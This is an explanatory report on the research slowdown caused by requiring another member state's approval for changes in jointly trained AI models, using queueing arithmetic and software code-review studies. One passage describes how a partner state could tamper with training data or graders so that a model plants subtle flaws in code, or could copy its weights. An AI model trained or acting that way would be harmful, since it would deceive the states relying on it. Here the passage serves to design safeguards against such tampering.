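# The speed cost of cross-national sign-off in AI training, and which steps need it

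## The training steps, the signatories and the kinds of approval

When several states train one AI model together, they must decide which changes to it need a second state's approval. Cross-national sign-off is the approval of a change by staff of at least one member state other than the proposer's. For example, a Polish or Dutch colleague might have to approve a French engineer's change to the training data. The strictest form is dual control, under which a step cannot go ahead until two authorised people from different states have each approved it. Safe-deposit boxes work on the same principle, with one key held by the customer and one by the bank. Sign-off slows research because a large model is built through a very long series of small changes, and any change that waits for approval also delays whatever depends on it.

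States would train models jointly mainly because of the scale required. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a policy proposal, puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, and concludes that mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier models (the most capable of their day) on their own. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland took a step towards joint training by initiating a shared research laboratory with the European Commission, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

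A smaller effort is already running. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition, reported in *Project Tapestry* on 1 September 2026 that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models by exchanging the models' parameters while keeping each site's data local. The coalition plans a frontier-scale attempt for summer 2027 at the earliest, if money and computing power allow. Its published design does not require one country's staff to approve another's changes. If anything, the design leans away from such approval, since no site waits for another beyond a set limit.

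There seems to be no multinational lab that trains frontier models under cross-national sign-off, and no published measurement of how much such a rule slows training. Estimates therefore have to rely on analogies with queueing arithmetic (the mathematics of waiting lines), with software teams that have timed their own reviews, and with bank supervisors and aviation authorities, who have long had to decide which changes a firm may make without asking first. The software teams are probably the most favourable of these analogies, because their reviewers usually share an employer.

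### What counts as a change, and how often it happens

Developers rarely publish the decisions behind a model, so this report takes the order of training steps from the few who do. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) documents a family of models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a model with 32 billion parameters. Any estimate of how often a frontier lab makes each kind of change is a rough judgement, and a lab with more staff presumably makes more changes.

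Pre-training, the long main run in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, takes most of the computing power, so developers first settle its main choices through experiments on small models. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to their 32-billion-parameter model. At this stage, researchers might change the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), a data source or the code. They make such changes many times a day, and most never reach the final model. Published running times leave out this research, which might have lengthened the timeline. For example, the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report for the large model, from the start of training to the last evaluation, cover only the application of a more or less finished recipe.

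Meanwhile other staff collect and filter data. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish data pools, the cleaned material available for training, from data mixes, the text the model actually trains on. For pre-training, the pool held 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) and the mix about 6 trillion. The team made the mix by choosing how much to take from each source and repeating some of the better documents. Models can write much of the text, and about 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. Staff also change the data many times a day, by editing a filter, adding a source, or rewording an instruction to the model that writes the synthetic text. One line in a filter can remove millions of documents, so a reviewer who reads only that line learns little about its effect.

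At some point the lab has to freeze the final data mixture, which is the set of data sources and their proportions for the main training run. For the stage after pre-training, Ettinger and colleagues let people test single sources in quick, separate loops, then ran central tests on whole candidate mixes. A signature would fit more naturally at the central tests than in the loops, because everyone's work already has to come together there.

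A "final" mixture can still change during training. The K2 Team trained their flagship on 7.05 trillion tokens of one mixture, then on 8.05 trillion tokens of an updated one. The updated mixture had more web text and shifted weight from source code towards reasoning about code. Four stages of mid-training followed, continuing the same kind of learning on more carefully chosen data. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, the mixture changes by a few percentage points at a time. Over three mid-training stages, the share of knowledge data rises from 10.50% to 14.23%, while the share of replayed pre-training data falls from 13% to 9%. Even counting every stage, the mixture was set only a few times per model: three for Olmo 3, five for ZGCM-1 and up to six for the K2 flagship.

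The main run involves few decisions, but at this scale hardware failures interrupt it constantly. Software then relaunches it from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The K2 Team treat these restarts as routine and reserve the word "interventions" for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. Only interventions seem to count as changes for the purposes of sign-off, and a well-planned run should need just a handful.

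It is harder to decide what kind of approval rollbacks need. When the K2 flagship's prediction error jumped, the standard response was to resume from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. Over 450,000 steps, the run went back further 40 times, including rollbacks triggered by monitoring software and by engineers. During one bad stretch, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and recovered only after a rollback to an earlier one. The team had deliberately left that loop without an automatic safeguard so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to decide how far to go back. If the engineer had needed approval from a foreign signatory who was asleep, the cluster would have kept repeating the same few hundred steps until that person woke up.

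Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. Its most consequential part is probably reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores come from a grader, which is a program or model that determines whether an answer or action earns reward, or from a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's outputs. The two overlap because a grader can be a model, but roughly, a grader checks something like whether code passed its tests, while a reward model rates something like the quality of a reply.

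The order of steps within post-training varies. Ettinger and colleagues put fine-tuning on worked examples first, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, as does *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of the flagship by reinforcement learning, merged them in a few minutes, and finally fine-tuned the merged model on worked examples.

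Post-training changes are edits to a grader, a reward model, a task or a training setting, and a busy lab probably makes them at least daily. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times because theory is little help in predicting which settings will work. Their whole post-training took about nine days, and the K2 flagship's took 13.3 days. On that schedule, a one-day wait that holds up everything else uses up roughly a tenth of the time.

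Most diagrams put evaluation last, but in practice labs run tests many times a day throughout the process. Running a test doesn't change the model and needs no signature. There is a stronger case for requiring one to edit the tests, because a lab chooses its data and checkpoints by the scores, so whoever edits the test suite has some say over which model comes out. This is true even when the edit is justified, as when Ettinger and colleagues dropped benchmarks that were too noisy to guide decisions. Labs edit tests much less often than they run them.

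Weight export means copying a model's trained parameters out of the jointly guarded computers. It is physically easy, since the K2 flagship's final weights take up 758 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary external drive. A lab needs to do it only a few times per model, unless it is built like Tapestry, where weights travel between countries as part of the training. A lab of that design could not treat every transfer as exceptional, because AI Alliance found that halving the number of merges between sites, with total training unchanged, made the result about a third worse. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the launch communiqué sets no licences for publishing the lab's models or their parameters, so how EFAI will handle weight export remains open.

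### Why the second signature should come from another state

Much of the benefit of a second reviewer doesn't depend on nationality. Any competent colleague can catch an honest mistake, such as a wrong proportion in a data mixture, and one at the next desk will probably catch it sooner than one in another country.

Hidden tampering and theft are different because the suspect may be a partner government. One member state might want the finished model to leave subtle flaws in the software it writes for the other members' ministries. Its staff could add suitable examples to the training data, or adjust a grader to reward such flaws. If both signatories come from that state, its government can instruct or pressure both of them, so the second signature adds almost no protection. Likewise, a state that wants a private copy of the weights would then need two of its own people instead of one, which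 it could easily arrange. A signatory from another member state answers, at least in principle, to a government that the tampering or theft would harm.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on models, data and code. Its point that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part also applies to sign-off. If a lab requires foreign signatures to export weights but not to edit graders, it has guarded against copying, but whoever edits the graders can still change the model's behaviour without foreign approval.

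A foreign signature adds little or nothing in some cases. If a criminal gang has bribed a lone employee, any honest second person can block that employee, whatever their nationality. A foreign signatory who cannot follow the code, or who approves requests without reading them, blocks nobody. In a seven-state lab, any two states willing to cover for each other can also get around a rule that requires one other state's approval. Requiring all seven signatures would close that gap but multiply the waiting time.

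Nationality is also an imperfect guide to allegiance. Libnanews reports that EFAI's lab will recruit its own researchers and have a consortium of the states as its shareholder. An Italian researcher there would be an employee of the lab rather than a representative of Italy. A state that wants assurance would probably have to send its own engineers, skilled enough to understand what they were signing.

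### Asking first, giving notice, reporting afterwards

Some changes can be made before they are signed off. A lab can sort its changes into tiers, with all the changes in a tier needing the same kind of approval.

Under prior approval, a change waits until the other party says yes. A homeowner who needs planning permission for an extension cannot start until the council grants it, however long that takes. Under prior notification, the change goes ahead after a fixed period unless the other party objects. For example, a landlord writes on Monday that a plumber will come on Thursday, and the tenant has until Wednesday to say no. Under later notification, one party makes the change and then reports it, so that the other can audit it and reverse it. For example, an employee buys a train ticket on the company card and hands in the receipt, and the accounts department can still ask for the money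 back.

In practice, these kinds of approval differ most when the other party doesn't answer. Under prior approval the work stops until they do, whereas under prior notification it can go ahead on a known date. The lab can plan around that date, but an overloaded reviewer then lets changes through unexamined instead of delaying them.

Later notification involves no waiting, but it works only if the lab can undo the change. This is often possible in training. For example, a lab can recover from a tampered filter by returning to a checkpoint from before the tampering and paying for the computing again, but only if it discovers the tampering. Exporting weights can't be undone, because nobody can recall a copy.

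## How waiting for approval slows research

Under prior approval, how long a lab waits depends on how busy the reviewers are, how many states must sign and how many questions they ask. How much research it loses depends on what its researchers can usefully do in the meantime. Simple arithmetic can show the effect of each factor, though the examples have to assume round numbers.

### One experiment after another

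Consider a researcher who runs one experiment at a time and uses each result to choose the next. If planning, running and reading an experiment takes a time T, she finishes one every T. If she must also wait a time W for approval before each one starts, she finishes one every T + W. Her rate falls by the fraction

W / (T + W).

Suppose an experiment takes 48 hours and a researcher must wait 24 hours for approval before each one. She loses a third of her time to waiting, and over 90 days she finishes 30 experiments instead of 45. The same work takes 50% longer. A 24-hour wait isn't a pessimistic assumption, since *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) describes 24 hours as a default expectation for finishing a review at two software companies, where the reviewers are colleagues.

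The same wait slows short experiments far more than long ones. A 24-hour wait cuts a researcher's rate by 86% if her tests take four hours, but cuts a team's rate by only about 3% if its run takes 30 days. This is a problem for a lab that relies on quick experiments with small models.

If a share p of experiments need approval, the average wait is pW and the loss becomes pW / (T + pW). If one experiment in ten needs approval, the researcher in the first example loses about 5% instead of 33%, even though each review takes as long as before.

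### Busy reviewers

The wait W also depends on how many requests the researchers send. Queueing theory describes this with a quantity called utilisation, which here means the share of reviewers' available time that incoming requests take up. For the simplest case, a single reviewer, Bestavros (2003), in *Elementary Queuing Analysis*, derives the average time between a request's arrival and its completion:

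average time = review time / (1 − utilisation).

If a review takes an hour on average, the formula gives these results:

| Utilisation | Average time from request to answer | Average number of requests with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 5 hours | 4 |
| 90% | 10 hours | 9 |
| 95% | 20 hours | 19 |

These hours include only time when the reviewer is available to review. Twenty hours is two and a half working days for a full-time reviewer, but about a week for a researcher who sets aside half of each day for reviews.

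Waiting times rise so steeply because a reviewer can't use idle hours to work on requests that haven't arrived yet. If six requests arrive on Wednesday after a Tuesday morning with none, a reviewer with plenty of spare time soon clears them, but one with very little may still be working through them when the next batch arrives.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* gives the same result in a form that is easier to use for planning. The average time a request takes is 1 divided by the reviewer's spare capacity. Someone who can do eight reviews a day and receives 7.6 requests has a spare capacity of 0.4, so a request takes 2.5 days on average. If the lab exempts one request in nineteen, the reviewer receives 7.2 a day, the spare capacity doubles, and the average time for the remaining requests halves. A lab with overloaded signatories could therefore save a lot of time by exempting even a few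 trivial changes.

The time a request takes also varies widely. In this model, its standard deviation equals its average, and about one request in twenty takes more than three times the average, which is more than 15 hours for a one-hour review at 80% utilisation.

When requests exceed 100% of the reviewer's capacity, the reviewer never catches up. If ten requests arrive each day and the reviewer can handle eight, the backlog grows by two a day. After 60 working days it holds 120 requests, and a new one has to wait 15 working days.

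The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few very long ones), that the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, that the queue can grow to any length, and that utilisation stays below 100%. Bestavros also assumes that the requests already waiting don't affect how many more arrive.

Some of these assumptions are probably too pessimistic for a lab. If every review took exactly an hour, the time spent queueing would halve, and at 80% utilisation the average turnaround would be three hours instead of five. Two reviewers are also faster if they share one queue than if they have separate ones. At 80% utilisation each, they would return a one-hour review in about 2.8 hours on average. However, cross-national sign-off makes sharing harder, because a lab might have only one or two people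 who can approve, say, a French edit to a grader.

Other assumptions are too rosy. Researchers tend to send requests in bunches, for instance just before a large run starts, and bunching lengthens queues.

The assumption that people keep sending requests regardless of the backlog is the least likely to hold. Researchers waiting for approval of one change have less reason to propose the next, and a reviewer with 120 pending requests will probably start skimming. The backlog in a real lab would therefore stop growing at some point, but only because researchers were proposing fewer changes or reviewers were checking them less carefully, so a short queue is poor evidence that a sign-off rule does little harm.

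### When several states must sign

A rule might require signatures from more than one other state. If the signatories work one after another and each takes an average time m, then k signatures take km. It is quicker to ask them all at once, in which case the change waits for the slowest. If the k waits are independent and follow the exponential distribution, the slowest averages

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k).

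This comes to 1.5m for two signatories and 2.28m for five. In a seven-state lab such as the European Future AI Initiative, approval by all six other members would take 2.45m.

*Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) derives the formula in a short proof, one answer at a time. With five answers outstanding, the first arrives after m/5 on average, because any of the five can be first. Exponential waits are memoryless, so having already waited a day doesn't make an answer any more imminent. The four remaining waits start afresh, and the next answer takes another m/4 on average, then m/3, m/2, and m for the last. The last answer accounts for almost half of the total wait.

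A theorem in Koski's *Order Statistics for Independent Exponential Variables* gives the average length of each gap between successive answers, so it also covers rules that require approval from only some of the states. If a change goes to all six other members and any two can approve it, the second answer arrives after an average of m/6 + m/5, or 0.37m, where m is the average time one state takes to answer. Requiring approval from two named states would take 1.5m, about four times as long. But under the looser rule all six members have to start reading every request, which greatly increases the total reviewing and raises utilisation, and therefore m. The rule also protects less, since the two quickest approvals may come from the states least inclined to look closely.

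Real waits aren't fully independent. If the same burst of requests reaches two reviewers, both slow down together, and the later answer takes somewhat less than 1.5 times the average. States also differ in how well they staff the job. If one signatory takes m on average and another takes 3m, the wait for both averages 3.25m, so the faster state adds only 0.25m to the slower one's average. A lab would gain more from finding more reviewers for the slowest signatory than from speeding up the others.

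The effects of the queue and the number of signatories multiply. With one-hour reviews and 80% utilisation, one signature takes five hours on average, and getting both of two signatures takes roughly 7.5, or about a working day. In the first example, that delay reduces the researcher's rate by a third. At 95% utilisation, the two signatures take about 30 working hours, or nearly four days, and her rate falls by about 65%, although each review still takes an hour.

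### Questions across time zones

This section has so far assumed that each signatory simply reads the request and approves it. But signatories who take the job seriously will often ask questions, and each question can restart the wait.

Suppose an engineer in Paris needs approval from a signatory in Montreal, six hours behind. If both work from nine to five, their hours overlap only from 15:00 to 17:00 in Paris. The engineer sends the request at 10:00 on Monday. If the signatory approves it on arriving at work, the wait is five hours. If the signatory instead asks a question that takes the engineer half a day of testing to answer, the answer is ready around noon on Tuesday and the signatory reads it at 15:00. A second such question postpones approval until 15:00 on Wednesday. The wait is 5 hours plus 24 for each question. If each experiment takes 48 hours, the engineer completes experiments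 at a rate 9% lower than with no approval step when there are no questions, 38% lower with one question and 52% lower with two.

When people share no working hours, the wait can be even longer. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has contributors around the world whose reviewers work in California. According to Chromium's *Minimizing Review Lag Across Time Zones*, one round of review can take up to 24 hours. If a reviewer rejects a change without suggesting an alternative, 48 hours can pass before the contributor can ask what to do instead, and another 24 before the answer arrives.

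Chauvin, Choudhury and Fang (2024) argue in *Working around the clock* that employees move some communication outside normal working hours to make up for time differences. This doesn't seem to make up for them fully, since an extra hour of time difference still reduced live communication by 11% at the large company they studied, according to Rice Business' *The Hidden Cost of Working Across Time Zones*.

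For the seven European states, time zones should hardly matter. Helsinki is one hour ahead of the other six capitals, so an engineer there shares seven office hours with a colleague in Paris or Warsaw. Holidays might delay them more. Many Finns take their long summer break in July and many French and Italians in August, so a project that needed a Finnish and an Italian signature could have two slow months in a row. Time zones would matter more for a partnership as spread out as Project Tapestry, as they do for Chromium.

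Translating the question and the answer lengthens every round, though usually not by much, since engineers will mostly write to each other in English and machine translation is quick. Training data is harder, because a signatory who can't read Finnish needs help to judge a batch of Finnish documents. If the translator takes half a day, so the reply misses the hours when both sides are working, the delay becomes a whole day.

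Software companies have found ways to reduce the number of review rounds, but a joint lab could adopt only some of them. Chromium advises reviewers to propose an acceptable fix rather than just ask a question, and a foreign signatory can do that too. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* recommends that reviewers in other time zones approve a change while leaving minor comments for the author to deal with. Chromium also suggests that a distant reviewer approve the overall approach and let someone in the author's time zone check the details. A joint lab couldn't safely adopt these last two practices, because they rely on trusting the author's side with the details, which is where a government would tamper with a model if it wanted to.

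### How many changes wait at once

A lab can calculate its approval backlog without modelling how its reviewers work. By Little's law, the average number of changes awaiting approval equals the average number submitted per working day multiplied by the average wait in working days. If a lab submits 1,300 changes each working day and each waits one working day for approval, 1,300 are pending on average. If the wait grows to three working days, 3,900 are pending.

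Little and Graves (2008) explain in *Little's Law* that the law holds regardless of how many reviewers there are, how much their review times vary or what order they work in. It does require the system to be roughly steady, with requests neither arriving faster nor piling up over time. They show that even this condition isn't needed if the system is empty at the start and end of the period measured, like a supermarket between opening and closing. The law would therefore apply to a training project that begins and ends with no pending requests, however unevenly the requests came in.

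Managers can also use Little's law to calculate the average wait without timing any reviews, by dividing the number of pending requests by the number that arrive each day. This would give member states an easy way to check a signatory's claim that it answers requests within a day.

Pending changes can also conflict with each other, which creates rework that the serial formula leaves out. Suppose two engineers edit the same data filter on Monday, and the first edit is approved on Tuesday. The second engineer wrote her edit for the old version of the filter, so she has to redo it and may need to seek approval again. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that slow reviews often force this kind of rework on software developers. Such conflicts would be much more common with 1,300 changes pending instead of a few dozen.

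### Running other experiments in the meantime

One could object that waiting for approval may slow research very little, because researchers start other work and the computing cluster runs other jobs in the meantime.

Waiting for approval makes each experiment take longer, but it doesn't have to reduce throughput, the number of experiments completed in a given time. By Little's law, throughput equals the number of experiments in progress divided by the time each one takes, including the wait. If approval stretches a 48-hour experiment to 72 hours, a researcher can keep up her old rate by having three experiments in progress for every two she had before. This needn't take more computing power, since an experiment waiting for a signature isn't running. If she is testing ten unrelated data sources, the wait delays the first result by a day but barely affects her pace after that.

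Waiting for approval slows research much more when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a researcher has to choose a data filter, then a learning rate that suits the filter, then a batch size (how many examples the model processes per training step) that suits both. With four options for each, she needs three rounds of four runs. If the runs in each round happen at the same time, the three rounds take six days without approval and nine with it. She can run other experiments during the three days of waiting, but she still settles the batch size three days later.

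She could avoid the extra rounds by trying every combination at once. This would take three days even with approval, but it would require 64 runs instead of 12. A well-funded company might accept that, but states short of computing power are less likely to.

A researcher could also request approval for her likely next steps while the current experiment is still running, so that a 24-hour wait during a 48-hour run adds no delay. But she doesn't yet know which step she will want, so she might submit three requests and use one. If everyone did this, a reviewer who was busy 30% of the time would be busy 90% of the time, and a one-hour review would take ten hours on average, including time in the queue, instead of about an hour and a half.

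Neither approach helps much on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the earliest date a model can be finished. The main run can't start until the lab has fixed the final data mixture. If approval of the mixture takes three days longer than planned, the model is three days late, whatever else the researchers get done. Steps off the critical path usually have some slack. If a new evaluation won't be needed for two weeks, it can wait a week for a signature without delaying the model. But steps with little slack can join the critical path once approvals delay them, so a lab that imposes waits everywhere can't assume its critical path will stay the same.

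The serial formula therefore probably overstates the loss for a lab with many independent ideas to test. It is more accurate for a small team following up one result after another, and for the last weeks before a deadline.

### Fewer, larger requests

Researchers can also adapt by bundling changes into fewer requests, which becomes more tempting as waits get longer. If someone puts ten changes into one request, a 24-hour wait averages 2.4 hours per change.

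Bundling makes mistakes harder to trace. If each change has a 5% chance of doing harm, a bundle of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one harmful change. When the model gets worse, the researcher doesn't know which change caused it. She has to test the changes separately, possibly with a new approval for each test, and the good changes are delayed until she finds the bad one.

Large requests are also slower to review. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists small changes and short review queues among the conditions associated with faster reviews. Google tells reviewers who receive an unmanageably large change to ask its author to split it. But when every request means a day's wait, a lab's engineers have an incentive to bundle requests together, and the larger bundles take longer to review, which lengthens the waits.

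*Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports that approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change board, is associated with slower delivery. Such approval tends to produce larger and less frequent releases, which carry a higher risk of failure. DORA describes this pattern as a vicious cycle. It also found no evidence that formal outside approval is associated with fewer failed changes.

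These are correlations, and some of the companies may have added approvals because their systems were already failing. DORA's measure of failure counts changes that break a service, which are mostly honest mistakes, so it is weak evidence of whether an outside reviewer would catch deliberate tampering. Bundling changes makes tampering harder to catch, since a signatory is more likely to miss one planted line among two thousand than among twenty.

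## Measured review delays in software teams

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a signatory takes 24 hours to answer. Software companies record when an engineer submits a change and when a colleague responds, so this assumption can be compared with real waits. None of these companies needed another state's approval, but some had overloaded reviewers, outside approvers or colleagues abroad, and a joint lab would probably have all three.

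### Waits under normal conditions

*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* reports that the median time to a first response was under a day in the projects it covers, and under eight hours in most of them. The reasons for longer waits are largely unknown, because reviewers explained the delay in only 2% of a random sample of reviews whose first response had taken more than eight hours. A joint lab would want signatories to record their reasons for delays, because otherwise a state that was stalling a partner's work would look the same as one whose engineers were busy.

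Approval often comes later than the first response. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of engineers who write software for researchers, most respondents received a final decision within a week, though many waited four to seven days for the first response. Most spent little time reviewing, with 84% spending no more than five hours a week on it.

Waits seem to be longer when the author and the reviewer don't share an employer. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) compares different organisations' guidance on review times. Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, and the software company Palantir wants reviews to take hours rather than days. The Linux project, whose contributors come from many companies, warns that a response might take more than a week at busy times, and asks people to wait at least a week before sending a reminder.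 A joint lab would fall in between, because its signatories would answer to different governments but would be paid to review. A typical wait of one to several days therefore seems a reasonable guess.

Reviews also take up the time of the engineer who wrote the change. According to figures from earlier research collected in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), Google's engineers spend about 60 minutes actively working on the average change between sending it for review and submitting it. An engineer who submits eight changes a week would spend a full working day on this. She can't work on other experiments during that time, as she can while waiting for a reviewer.

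### A company whose reviewers fell behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when review requests grow beyond what reviewers can handle. It follows a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI tools to double the number of changes each of them got accepted per month within a year. The study measured review times from company records of 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) by 802 developers.

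The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

Careful reviews became slower. He et al. call a review substantive if a human wrote at least one comment. They measured cycle time, from the author's first saved piece of work to the change's acceptance or rejection. For changes with a substantive review, the 90th percentile was about 63 hours before the surge, meaning that a tenth of them took longer than that. It peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. These figures include time spent writing the code, so they overstate the wait for approval.

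Across all accepted changes, the 90th percentile peaked near 66 hours and then fell because fewer changes were getting a careful review. The share of accepted changes with a substantive review dropped from a peak of about 48% before the target was announced to about 21%. Suppose half of all changes get a careful review and take 60 hours, while the other half take 10. The average is 35 hours. If only a fifth get a careful review and the rest still take 10 hours, the average falls to 22 hours, even though carefully reviewed changes now take 70. A 90th percentile can also fall when fewer changes are in the slow group.

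The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median human reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

This suggests that each person does a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing. Among all changes, not only accepted ones, the share that received a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%. Since there were 3.1 times as many changes, the company was doing about 1.7 times as many substantive reviews, which is not much more than the growth in the number of reviewers. A joint lab that needs more careful reviews will probably have to find more reviewers, because sending more requests to the same people mostly produces more approvals without careful review.

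It may also explain why the delays weren't worse. In the simple queueing formula, a reviewer whose utilisation doubles from 45% to 90% takes 5.5 times as long to answer. The company's slowest carefully reviewed changes took less than twice as long, even at the peak. If every change had needed a careful review, as under a strict sign-off rule, the queue would presumably have grown much longer.

The decline in human review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly, and engineers weren't disproportionately likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. For routine changes, the missing reviews may not have been catching much, which would favour saving careful reviews for the riskiest changes, as Meta tries to do by scoring changes for risk. But He and colleagues note that counting reverts and quick fixes misses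 many defects, including those that only make the software harder to maintain.

The company was also unusual in that it didn't limit its engineers' spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the tools helped most. The monthly figures for the slowest changes are noisy, and other things may have changed at the same time. Among changes by the same author in the same month, though, AI-written ones took about 20% longer than others of similar size to get from first human review to a decision. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework doesn't seem to be the reason.

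### Approval by people outside the team

DORA, whose research on change boards came up earlier, stands for DevOps Research and Assessment. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on technology risk at financial firms, has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.

DORA's best-known figure on approvals comes from the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, which draws on six years of research covering over 31,000 professionals. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers", the group with the weakest results on measures such as how quickly and how often they release software, if their organisation required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes. The figure compares the likelihood of being in that group, so it doesn't mean that outside approval makes work take 2.6 times as long, and it can't be converted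 into hours of waiting.

DORA's survey could have missed a safety benefit from outside approval, so its failure to find one is weaker evidence than it sounds. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists statements about respondents' workplaces, such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation." For the time from finished code to release, respondents chose from broad ranges such as one day to one week. For the share of changes that degrade a service and need fixing, the lowest range was 0% to 15%, so a company that used outside approval to cut its failure rate from 14% to 2% would have given the same answer before and after.

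The survey also cannot establish cause and effect, since fragile systems may have led some companies to add approvals. Respondents rated both the approval process and the results, so someone frustrated with their employer might have given both low ratings. Settling the question would take something like an experiment in which a company introduced outside approval for a random half of its teams. The next section covers the UK financial regulator's data on bank changes, which at least do not rely on employees' impressions.

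Outside approval probably slows delivery to some extent, if only because it adds a wait. *Accelerate*, a book from the same research programme, claims that approval by an outside body is worse than no approval process at all, but the survey evidence can't support a conclusion that strong.

Instead of change boards, DORA recommends having a teammate approve each change, so that nobody controls the whole process alone. It objects to the boards partly because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A joint lab could avoid much of this problem by mixing nationalities within each team. A Dutch engineer who works on the data filters every day could then give the second signature on a French colleague's edit, without sending it to a committee. But close colleagues may find it awkward to refuse each other, and a signatory who depends on the team's goodwill might become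 less willing to ask difficult questions.

A simpler improvement is to make the rules easy to follow. In the 2019 survey, respondents who had a clear process for getting changes approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. This is another correlation, but it takes little effort for a lab to tell its engineers which changes need a foreign signature and who can give it.

### Teams split between countries

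The best-known measurements of cross-border delay come from the telecoms company Lucent in the late 1990s. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) used two years of records from two departments that shared no staff or sites. It covered 2,227 changes in the department with engineers in Britain, Germany and India, and 4,974 in the one with engineers in the United States and Ireland.

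| Department | Average time, one site | Average time, two or more sites |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany and India | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| United States and Ireland | 7 days | 18 days |

In both departments, changes that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long as single-site changes, measured from the first submission of code to the last. But when Herbsleb and Mockus compared changes that were alike in other ways, such as size and the number of people involved, crossing sites no longer made a significant difference. Cross-site changes were slower mainly because more people worked on them. They weren't noticeably larger and didn't affect more parts of the software.

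Distance may still have caused delay by causing more people to get involved. An engineer in Germany who doesn't know which colleague in Britain understands a piece of code might have to go through two others to find out. If so, comparing only changes that involved the same number of people hides part of the delay that distance causes.

In a joint lab, the delay from each signature depends on how many people have to be involved. A signatory who knows the code and can decide alone might add much less delay than the Lucent figures suggest, but one who has to consult a security official and two specialists at home could add as much or more. Herbsleb and Mockus measured people working on a change together, and approving a finished change should usually take less contact.

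Their survey of 92 employees comes closer to measuring how much sign-off slows work, because it asked about delays while waiting for information, a discussion or a decision. Respondents reported about two such delays a month whether the other person was local or at another site, but local delays averaged 0.9 days and cross-site delays averaged 2.4. These averages seem to count people who reported no delays as zero, so actual delays probably lasted longer. If a researcher runs 48-hour experiments one after another and waits before each, a 0.9-day wait would reduce the number she completes in a given period by about 31%, and a 2.4-day wait by about 55%.

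Respondents also had much less contact with colleagues at other sites. In an average week they dealt with 16 people at their own site and about five elsewhere, and they found distant colleagues harder to identify and reach. They said they helped overloaded colleagues equally at their own and other sites, but that distant colleagues helped them less than local ones did. These answers can't all be accurate, since most of the distant colleagues were answering the same survey. A state's signatories could similarly believe they were answering their partners promptly when they weren't, which is a good reason for a lab to measure the waits.

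These records are more than 25 years old, and engineers now have video calls, shared online workspaces and better review tools. Distance may therefore delay work less than it did at Lucent. It still matters because time differences reduce live communication, but there seems to be no recent study that isolates their effect on review times.

### Automated reviewers

AI tools can now review a change within minutes. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) collected 248,641 changes that AI tools had both written and reviewed on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Among the changes with enough data to time the first response, the median wait was 4.7 minutes when the same product wrote and reviewed the change and 1.2 minutes when different products did. The gap seems to come mostly from which tools appear in each group, since individual tools' medians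 ranged from half a minute for Google's Gemini Code Assist to almost 18 minutes for Copilot.

If a five-minute automated check were enough for approval, a researcher who runs four-hour tests one after another would complete about 2% fewer tests than with no wait, compared with 86% fewer if she had to wait 24 hours each time. But a tool's first response isn't an approval decision, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't measure whether the tools' comments were correct. They cite earlier research in which developers accepted only a minority of the suggestions from CodeRabbit, a widely used review tool.

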